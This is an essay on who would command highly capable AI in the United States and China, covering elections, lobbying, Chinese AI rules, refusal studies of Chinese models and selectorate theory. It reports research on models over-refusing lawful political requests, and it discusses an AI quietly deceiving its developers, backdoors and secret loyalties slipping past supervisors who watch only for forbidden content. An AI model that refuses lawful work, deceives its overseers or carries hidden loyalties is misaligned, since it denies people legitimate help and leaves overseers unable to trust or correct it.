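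Classifying an AI project would hide more of it from voters. Most members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for, and Truman got his first full briefing on it only after becoming president. Congress now has intelligence committees that receive secret briefings, so a few elected representatives would probably know about a classified AI project. But they couldn't tell their voters, and an official who did could go to prison.

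### What voters wanted from AI policy

Most disputes about AI are still public, so they can show whether American opinion influences the people in power. Americans grew more worried about AI during 2026, amid a backlash against data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI systems. In NBC's November midterm exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

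Estimates of how much this affected their votes depend on the question asked. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in the same exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Yet *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. The two results can both be right, because someone asked about data centres alone can call them a major factor, then name the cost of living when asked what mattered most. Buchanan's respondents still put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

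Voters had the most direct influence in local ballot contests about data centres, where they sided against development in 40 of 41 cases. Politicians also noticed this opposition. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. A campaign group found that some permits still went through, and Abbott lost the election to a Democrat who said the pause was "in name only".

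These votes are not evidence of who voters think should command AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent of adults and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. If a town refuses a data centre because of the noise, the company can still train the same model somewhere else.

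Party loyalty also limits the risk that voters will punish politicians over data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured Democrats for the House by 48 percent to 25, and the association remained after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. That doesn't prove data centres won votes for the Democrats, since people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against an industry close to him.

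### What Washington did

The industry and the White House have tried for more than a year to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces these attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Federal Trade Commission then asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws.

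None of these measures is a law passed by Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports privacy lawyer Alan Butler's argument that neither a president nor an agency alone can override state laws. The measures can still discourage states from regulating AI. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it. Connecticut, however, passed a broad law even though a technology trade group had asked the governor to veto it.

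The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 didn't settle the matter, because it is voluntary. By early December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), so none had overridden the states' rules.

The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers to disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November, after the elections, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. She may have been responding to voters, or Democrats may already have wanted the change and gained the majority they needed to pursue it. The change may not become law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats will have 56 of its 100 seats. If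 Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 members of the House if everyone votes. Democrats have at least 259 in the House.

Congress moved faster on the price of electricity. Six days after the election, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct a federal regulator to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists bills on the safety of the most advanced models, but divided government makes their prospects uncertain. The pattern fits Enns's account of American politics, in which the public has most influence over visible matters that people feel strongly about. Electricity costs appear on a monthly bill, so they are more visible to most voters than how an AI company divides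 authority between its board and its chief executive.

### Did the industry buy its way out?

Groups backed by technology money spent heavily in the 2026 elections, with mixed results. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won election to Congress. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

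Those win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Money seems to have mattered more in a primary, where fewer people vote and party labels don't help them choose. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, when he sought a Democratic nomination for Congress in June. He lost, even though Public First had spent $15 million to support him. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas in the general election, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

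Donors' money may achieve more after the election than during it. A company that wants no new rules needs to stop a bill at only one of several stages, while the bill's supporters must get it through all of them. Companies also have ties to the executive branch. Transformer notes that Trump's leading AI appointees had worked for or invested in technology firms, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund.

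AI companies and investors have used the argument for an American-led AI future in this lobbying. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it as a reason to loosen copyright rules. Transformer isn't a neutral outlet, since its main funder also supports work on the dangers of AI. A lobbyist's argument can also still be correct. But the industry weakens its claim that democratic values require an American victory when it uses that claim to avoid rules that most Americans seem to want.

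The technology industry is divided, so this isn't simply capture by one industry. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic wants to stop those sales. Technology money funded both sides of the fight over Bores. This resembles what the commenter on Gelman's blog conjectured, that ordinary voters help choose between positions that some faction of the rich already supports. One such faction supports stricter safety rules. A general pause in AI development has much less money behind it, although William Lawrence of Michigan called for one and won a seat in the House.

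### Who could still stop a misuse?

The courts could order a president or a chief executive to stop misusing a very powerful system, but courts are slow. Anthropic waited about six months for its first full victory, and the Defense Department was already removing Claude from its work during that time. Anthropic then lost the second case. Courts also depend on officials to carry out their orders.

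Congress can demand documents, question executives under oath and refuse to pay for a programme. The new Democratic committee chairs have promised many investigations of AI companies and of the administration's dealings with them. They have also begun to argue about who will conduct them, and Lau and colleagues report that some lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A separate group of more than two dozen House members from both parties plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, but it cannot give companies orders.

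States can act when the federal government does not, and a company that wants to do business in California has to obey its rules. But states have little power over a classified federal project. The press can expose such a project if someone tells reporters about it. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported American intelligence officials' suspicions about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Twenty-five days later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, after its own agents had investigated the company for months without that result. That is quick for a government, but the reporters were following a company that had already been under suspicion for some time.

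The people who build and run the systems could act much sooner, because they may learn of a misuse before outsiders do and can refuse to take part. They have forced companies to change course before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many employees objected to the group's role in defeating Bores. In July 2026, AI company staff also issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Executives can ignore a letter, but they find it harder to ignore staff who are hard to replace and might leave for a competitor.

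Employees aren't representative of the American public, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the executive the board had tried to remove. Employees with valuable shares would also lose money if they wrecked the company. Still, a chief executive who needs several hundred engineers to run a system has to give orders that most of them will accept. That protection would last only until the AI could do the engineers' work.

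## Who would decide how decisive AI is used in China, and what would restrain them?

Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI build most of China's strongest AI models. If one of them built decisive AI, its executives would be the first people able to give it orders, as an American company's executives would be in the United States. But the Chinese executives would be much less likely to keep control if their government tried to take it. Anthropic sued the Defense Department and won one of its two cases, whereas a Chinese company would have to sue in courts that work under the party's leadership.

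### From the companies to Xi Jinping

AI companies deal mostly with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In 2023, it and six other government bodies, including the police ministry, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the main rules on AI that generates text, images and video. The regulator answers to a party commission on cybersecurity, which Xi Jinping chairs. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee, heads a separate party commission on science and technology.

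Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the careers of Chinese leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, that Ding is in charge of AI because he also runs the cybersecurity commission's office. It is doubtful that Ding runs that office, because it is the same organisation as the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and Zhuang Rongwen signed the 2023 rules as the regulator's director. But Ding probably matters anyway, because Xi trusts him. Ding had worked directly under Xi for only one year, in Shanghai, when he moved to Beijing in 2013 to help manage the information that reached Xi's desk. Shih has asked people in Shanghai why Xi trusts Ding so much, and none of them know.

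Xi makes a great many decisions himself. Shih estimates that Xi and his colleagues hold policy meetings on about 270 days a year. Before each meeting, Xi gets a briefing book that sets out the options, and what he says in the meeting becomes policy. The people who write the options must have a lot of influence over decisions on technical subjects, which Shih doubts Xi understands in detail. They would have less influence over a question as simple and important as who commands the most powerful weapon in the country.

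### What the party can make a company do

The best-documented powers are those in the 2023 rules. Any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. Inspectors can make a company explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and can suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation. According to CEIAS, a research institute, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

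The regulator also makes companies change models that are already in use. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe a campaign the regulator ran from April to July 2025. The regulator said that the AI company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

The state also influences which companies can grow. Shih says that state banks lend to companies in strategic industries even if those companies may never make a profit, and that experts at the industry ministry tell the banks which ones have real technology. The state can also ruin companies. Shen and Kessler estimate that the crackdown that began with Ant Group cut $1.1 trillion from the value of China's technology industry.

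The party's powers inside the companies are harder to assess. State-backed funds hold 1 percent stakes, each with a board seat, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and party rules require a party branch wherever at least three members work. These arrangements are public, but outsiders rarely learn what a state-appointed director or a party branch does when a company decides how to train a model. Shih is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can shut the system down on the party's behalf. He may well be right, but he infers this from such teams that he says exist in every major Chinese internet company, and he doesn't claim to have seen one at DeepSeek.

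A revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law might give the army a formal way to get companies' data. The revision, which lawmakers reviewed in August 2026, sets rules for collecting and using data, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It is unclear whether the army could use it to demand an AI model, but the leadership probably wouldn't need the law to get one.

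### The AI law that hasn't arrived

China has no comprehensive AI law either. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) reports that a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work on one. In May 2026, the council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. A vice minister of justice also called the legislation a priority for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. But National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 drafts the council planned to submit that year.

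The national legislature's standing committee met again in November. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it passed laws on corruption, Antarctica and water, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but did not pass an AI law. It also removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, though the report gives no reason.

Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* presents China's delay in passing a general AI law as deliberate, with China regulating particular uses first and writing the general law "once the necessary conditions are in place". This is a sensible approach to a technology that changes every few months, but even an excellent law would mostly bind companies. It would restrain the leadership only if it gave some court or official the power to block decisions by the Standing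 Committee, which no Chinese law does.

### How much power has Xi concentrated?

In March 2018, China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to abolish the president's two-term limit. The presidency has little power of its own. Xi's power comes from leading the party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and neither post had a term limit. But his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had given up all three posts after about ten years, and after the vote, officials had little reason to expect Xi to do the same. Officials can delay a leader's orders and build ties with possible successors when they expect him to go, but doing so is much more dangerous if they expect him to stay.

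Xi also changed where the leadership makes decisions. According to Shih, members of the Standing Committee used to be roughly equal in rank, so they could argue, and they sometimes overruled the general secretary. Xi moved many decisions into smaller groups that he chairs, where nearly everyone else is a minister, vice premier or provincial governor who would never contradict him. Politburo members also used to have some independence in their own policy areas, but Shih says Xi now purges those who are slow to comply.

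The purges have gone furthest in the army. The party expelled two former defence ministers in June 2024. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Miao Hua, who had run the army's political department. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the commission's seven members in 2022, only Xi and the head of the army's anti-corruption body were left.

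Some observers think these purges show that Xi can remove anybody. Others think he wouldn't need to remove so many generals if he were sure of them. Both could be true. He Weidong and Miao Hua had served in Fujian province, where Xi spent years getting to know officers, building them a dormitory and joining an anti-aircraft unit. If Xi can't rely on men from that circle, he has a strong reason to want weapons that don't depend on anyone's loyalty.

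The next party congress is due in 2027, when Xi will be 74. Before he took office, leaders who were 68 or older at the time of a congress usually retired. He ignored that custom in 2022, and none of the men he promoted to the Standing Committee that year was an obvious successor. A fourth term looks likely, though outsiders have often misjudged Chinese elite politics. If he stays and somebody builds decisive AI in the next few years, Xi would most likely be the ruler who decides how China uses it.

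### Could anyone still refuse him?

The Politburo Standing Committee formally decides by majority vote, so four of its seven members could overrule Xi. But the first member to suggest it would need to know that at least three others agreed, and any colleague he asked might report him. Ordinary citizens face the same problem when they want to protest but don't know who will join them.

In 1987 and 1989, party elders led by Deng Xiaoping forced out general secretaries they considered too soft on protest. The elders had fought in the revolution, and many generals were personally loyal to them, so they had power that the general secretary couldn't take away. No retired leader has comparable authority today, and the current members of the Standing Committee owe their places to Xi.

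Officers can also refuse orders, as Major General Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when he would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the troops went in, and a military court sent him to prison for five years. His refusal might have stopped the operation if several other commanders had joined him. Purges make joint refusal less likely, because officers who have seen their superiors vanish have good reason not to confide in one another.

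Local governments do about 85 percent of China's public spending, but provincial leaders have limited independence because the central government has collected the most valuable taxes since 1994 and returns much of the money with conditions attached. Provinces also earned income from selling land, but that has shrunk since the property market fell. They lost some of their coercive power in 2018, when the Central Military Commission took sole command of the armed police, whom local officials could previously call out. A governor can still carry out an order slowly or badly, which helps in resisting a policy that needs thousands of local officials but would help much less against an order that a few people in Beijing gave directly to an AI system.

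The strongest restraint on Xi might turn out to be the few people he would depend on to operate the AI and tell him truthfully what it was doing. They could refuse his orders or secretly make the AI obey someone else. Either would restrain Xi without giving citizens any influence.

### How official values get into Chinese models

The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the party adopted in 2012. The list includes prosperity, democracy, equality, patriotism and friendship, and most people anywhere would agree with much of it. The same article of the rules bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

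A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns these principles into tests. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires companies to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be free of 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed to produce illegal content, and answer all others, so a company can't comply by refusing everything. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard. The American research centre that translated it doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies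 compete so fiercely.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent. One Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

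The gap might come from the models' training data rather than government rules, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. But each model refused only somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on harmless questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important cause but acknowledge that comparing existing models can't prove it.

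Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed a sharper test by giving models the same political request several times and changing only the country. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests about China, 24 percent about a foreign country and 29 percent about an imaginary one. Moonshot's Kimi, for instance, offered a detailed plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the place names to Chinese ones, it declined to help and recommended official channels.

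They also varied whether the request supported or criticised the government, and whether the user wanted to express an opinion or bring people together. The Chinese models refused these shares of the requests:

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% | 54% |
| Criticises the government | 42% | 66% |

The models are more willing to criticise the government than to organise a peaceful rally in its favour. King, Pan and Roberts found that human censors drew much the same line in 2011, when they deleted posts about crowds regardless of their politics. The models are less precise than those censors because they also refuse many complaints that couldn't bring out a crowd, even though they can identify such complaints. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify requests instead of answering them, the three that never refused this task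 correctly labelled 95 percent of the critical opinions as posing no such risk. Companies probably block more than the state needs because a regulator will punish them for blocking too little.

American models also show some of this pattern. They refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none about foreign countries. Liu and colleagues also couldn't show that Chinese models as a group are unusually cautious about politics compared with other sensitive subjects. The difference they found could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out two American models. Some official Chinese material reaches American models through their training data. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that found versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the time.

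When a model refuses to help with a lawful, patriotic rally, the refusal protects the party from people organising for any reason, even one that fits the official value of patriotism. So the values that companies have most reliably put into Chinese models are the leadership's security concerns, which are different from the values of Chinese people and even from the party's own published list.

The values that China tests AI models for may not go into decisive AI at all. The 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a system that a company kept internal wouldn't have to pass the tests. The tests also don't cover whether a model would refuse an order from the leadership to harm citizens.

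### Does public concern move AI policy?

Some Chinese AI rules protect users. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft would have made companies remind people to take a break after two hours and bring in a human if a user talked about suicide. Many parents would presumably welcome such rules. But the party gives up nothing by imposing them, and the draft repeated the usual demand to uphold the core socialist values.

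Protecting jobs is a harder test, because it could slow an industry that the leadership wants to grow. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work with AI and dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract that a major change in circumstances has made impossible to carry out. The company said AI was such a change. It lost, on the grounds that it had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't make its worker bear the whole burden of that choice. The government has publicised similar rulings that protect workers.

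These rulings make it more expensive to replace people but don't forbid it. An employer can still retrain workers, move them to other jobs or pay them to leave. The rulings apply a labour law that has been in force since 2008, so they aren't evidence that public worry about AI led to a new policy. In August 2025, the State Council adopted a plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. The state appears willing to soften the effects of automation while encouraging companies to automate faster.

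Its response to youth unemployment was similarly mixed. In June 2023, a record 21.3 percent of people aged 16 to 24 in the urban labour force were unemployed. The government has since offered companies up to 1,500 yuan for each unemployed young person or recent graduate they hire, and has told state-owned companies to recruit more of them. But in August 2023, it stopped publishing the figure. When it resumed in January 2024, it left out students, and the rate was 14.9 percent. Excluding students is defensible, but officials could have kept publishing the old figure during the five months they worked on the new one.

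A leadership would have reason to pay companies to hire young people whether it cared about them or only feared what millions of jobless graduates might do. Its motives are easier to judge from how it treats people who need help but can't cause trouble. Elderly farmers are a good example, because they are poor, scattered and unlikely to organize protests in Beijing. In 2025 the national minimum pension for people outside the employee pension system, most of them rural, was 143 yuan (about $20) a month, while retired urban employees typically got more than 3,000 yuan. Part of the gap reflects the contributions that employees and their companies paid for decades. The government has also raised the minimum repeatedly, which suggests that fear isn't the whole explanation. But a leadership moved mainly by people's need would probably have raised it much further.

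Shen and Kessler report that China's censors suppress both evidence of rural poverty and displays of extravagant wealth. This suggests that the government is worried about resentment, since a government trying to help the poor would want people to know about poverty.

The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each of the two motives matters, and individual officials surely differ. But fear of unrest seems to explain much of what the government does for people who worry about work. If AI made unrest harmless, the government would lose that reason to help them.

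### Would a party obsessed with power control AI better?

Shih argues that the party's fixation on its own power could make it a careful supervisor of AI. He points to a speech at Davos in which Ding said that China shouldn't go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are. Shih thinks the party fears that a foreign enemy, a company or one of its own factions could use AI to take power from it. He expects it to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, ready to stop the system. He thinks American companies, by contrast, are mostly racing to build the most powerful AI.

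The argument has some force. Even a party indifferent to humanity would have reason to want an off switch, since an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's. The party already has experience putting inspectors into private companies. The 2025 standard also calls for developers to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Such checks might help uncover a secret loyalty to a company's founder.

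But supervisors watching for forbidden content could miss an AI that is out of control. Shih's example of what would make the party shut down a model is a flood of material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. An AI that was quietly deceiving its developers might never mention Falun Gong. Supervision also works only if people report bad news, and officials were afraid to tell Xi that zero-COVID was failing. Someone at an AI company who wanted to stop a project that Xi cared about would have similar reasons to keep quiet. Shih also says that Xi badly wants to beat the United States in technology, and China's leaders welcomed DeepSeek's success in 2025 enthusiastically.

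Even if Shih is right about all of it, he has shown only that the party would keep AI under control, not whose interests the AI would serve. If the inspectors did their jobs perfectly and decisive AI did exactly what the Standing Committee told it to, the committee could order it to pay every citizen an equal share of the income from AI, or to pay only the party's supporters. The controls would work equally well in both cases, and they would make a bad order more dangerous because the AI couldn't refuse it.

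Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape everyone's control could therefore reasonably count Shih's argument in China's favour, but someone who mainly fears what a ruler would do with obedient AI should count it against China. Shih expects the party to supervise AI closely because he thinks it puts its own power above nearly everything else, including public health and economic growth. He sums up its attitude to the harm done by bad policy as "Some people die, whatever." If he is right about the party, it would have the same priorities when deciding what to use AI for.

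## Why do rulers need citizens' cooperation, and how could AI remove the need?

Xi Jinping has no superior, but he still needs other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fly aircraft. An American president does too, and a company's chief executive needs engineers. Rulers must give these people a reason to cooperate, so even selfish rulers usually spend something on others. How much they spend, and on whom, depends partly on how many people they need.

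### Buying the support of 500 people or 50

In their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out selectorate theory. It explains how governments behave by the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler must keep. In an American presidential election, the selectorate is the voters, and the winning coalition is about half of them in enough states to win. In China, the coalition is probably whichever generals, security chiefs and senior officials could together bring Xi down. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020), leaders with larger coalitions put more emphasis on effective public policy.

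Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present this as a choice about how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend. She can share them among the W members of her winning coalition, who then get 1,000/W each. Or she can buy a public good, such as clean air or honest courts, that is worth 5 units to every resident, including the coalition's members. The members prefer the public good when W is above 200, because each member's share of the budget would then be less than 5 units.

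| Size of the winning coalition | Private payment to each member | Value of the public good to each resident |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 5 |
| 200 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 | 5 |

A ruler who needs 500 people therefore buys the public good. If AI takes over the work of 450 of them, she can pay the remaining 50 people 20 units each and give everyone else nothing. The public good was worth 50,000 units in total to the country's 10,000 residents, and the payments are worth only 1,000, but that difference doesn't affect her decision.

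The example assumes that the ruler cares only about staying in power. A ruler with a coalition of 50 who also wanted citizens to live well might still buy the public good, but a rival could then offer the coalition's members 20 units each to switch sides.

The selfish ruler may not have to pay them the full 20. If 5,000 people are eligible for the coalition and a rival would choose 50 of them at random, a member who helped the rival into power would have only a one in a hundred chance of a lasting place. Members facing those odds will stay loyal for less, and the ruler can keep the difference.

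AI could also push rulers back towards providing public goods by making those goods cheaper. If AI doctors cost almost nothing, the same 1,000 units might buy health care worth 50 to each resident. The coalition would then prefer health care to cash whenever it had more than 20 members. Economic growth alone wouldn't have this effect. If the budget and the value of the public good both grew tenfold, the coalition of 50 would choose between 200 units each in cash and a public good worth 50 to each of them, and would still take the cash. Real people do care less about extra money once they are rich, so a ruler with an enormous budget might satisfy her supporters and have plenty left for everyone else, though she wouldn't need to spend it on them.

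Americans who lose their jobs can still vote, so AI might not shrink an American president's coalition. Most retired Americans do no paid work, yet politicians in both parties promise to protect their pensions. China's elderly farmers, who can't vote for national leaders, get very small pensions. The comparison is rough because the United States is much richer and its pensioners paid contributions, but it suggests that people can have influence without being useful workers.

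But votes protect people only if somebody enforces the result. A president who lost an election and wanted to stay would need officials to ignore the count and armed people to keep him in the White House. Today he would have to persuade thousands of them. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed him, he could stay in power with the support of a handful of technicians instead of tens of millions of voters.

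A Chinese leader depends on fewer people than an American one does. If his coalition is already below the threshold, say at 150 members, AI that cut it to 50 would make the remaining members richer without changing what the public gets. So AI might have a larger effect on how rulers treat ordinary people in the United States than in China. This is only what the model implies, and the model leaves out revolt, which Chinese leaders clearly worry about.

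### Why revolt led to votes

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. This raises the question of why the elites didn't just give these men money and stay in charge.

They answered that nobody would have believed the promise. Suppose a revolution would give each worker land worth 10 units a year, but workers are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of ten. In a year when workers could revolt, the rich promise each of them 15 units a year for ever. Workers expect the rich to pay only while a revolt is possible, so the promise is worth only about 1.5 units a year on average, and they revolt. If the rich instead give them the vote, workers can set taxes every year. Even if that brings each worker only 12 units a year, they do better than by revolting, and the rich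 keep more than they would after a revolution.

This theory fits some cases better than others. Britain widened its electorate in 1832 after riots at home and a revolution in France, but fear of revolution does not explain votes for women nearly as well. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a wider vote because it would make politicians spend on public goods, such as sanitation, instead of favours for a few. If they are right, some elites would share power without the threat of revolution.

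If AI could defeat every uprising, the workers in the example would never have a year when they could bargain by threatening revolt. Rulers would lose one reason to grant the vote, and people who already had it couldn't protect it with that threat.

Rulers can also respond to the threat by making it harder to revolt. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, a leader facing revolution can restrict freedom of assembly and information, or appease potential revolutionaries with more public goods. The choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. People who can't meet or share information are usually less productive, so these restrictions reduce the taxes a leader can collect from their work. The loss is much smaller for a leader who relies on income from oil or AI.

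### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function, and that competition to use AI could end this dependence even if no ruler set out to seize power. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they say that states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later. China has also educated its people for two generations, but it isn't a democracy.

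Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which a state depends on its citizens:

- Citizens pay taxes. Roughly 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, so a government that wants revenue gains from having healthy, skilled people in jobs. If AI did most of the work, the government would gain more from looking after data centres.
- Citizens staff the army and the police. A government can't treat the families of its soldiers too badly, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. AI could replace the soldiers and help the government stop protests before they grow.
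- People write, interpret and enforce the law, and often use their own judgment when they apply it. AI might apply the law more consistently, but it might also draft laws too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

Governments could replace people with AI without any single decision looking like an attack on citizens. A ministry might replace its clerks to save money, and an army might replace its pilots because a rival army has done so. Parliament might still vote, but its members would ask AI systems what to propose and how to word it. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are now but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs while the economy grows. On this account, rulers may lose influence too, because a president who can't follow the reasoning behind AI advice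 has little real control over decisions.

If AI replaced workers, an American president and a Chinese leader would lose different reasons to care about them. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in about four-fifths of American federal revenue, so mass unemployment would be a fiscal disaster unless Congress taxed AI instead. China collects far more from companies and sales than from personal income, so its government depends on workers mainly for what they make and buy. A company head needs customers, but might need the public less if the company sold mostly to other firms run by AI.

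Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the usual remedy for lost wages, payments from the government, would leave people needing the government more than it needs them. A government that relies on taxes from its people, by contrast, needs them to keep working and paying. In the earlier example, a ruler who pays out 40 percent of the income from AI can threaten to pay nothing. Giving each citizen a share in the companies might strengthen people's position, though a government that no longer feared them could confiscate the shares.

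They may be right that the state's dependence on people matters more than elections do, but they can't prove it from history, because no state has ever been able to do without people. They acknowledge that the same fact makes it easy to miss how much this dependence matters.

Their argument must also account for the possibility that AI will strengthen citizens. AI could help someone without a lawyer fight an eviction, find the one corrupt contract among thousands or explain a long bill to the voters it affects. To offset a ruler's advantage, citizens would need AI that was nearly as capable as the ruler's, that would help them against the ruler and that the ruler couldn't switch off. In China, the leading models already refuse most requests to organise people, even in support of the government. In the United States, companies often use their strongest models themselves for months before the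 public can. Even well-informed citizens couldn't counter decisive AI, so they would have to use their own AI earlier, while they could still get laws passed.

### A general who refused

Soldiers who refuse orders are supposed to be a last protection against a ruler, but one officer's refusal may not be enough. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. His superiors replaced him, and his army took part in the crackdown without him.

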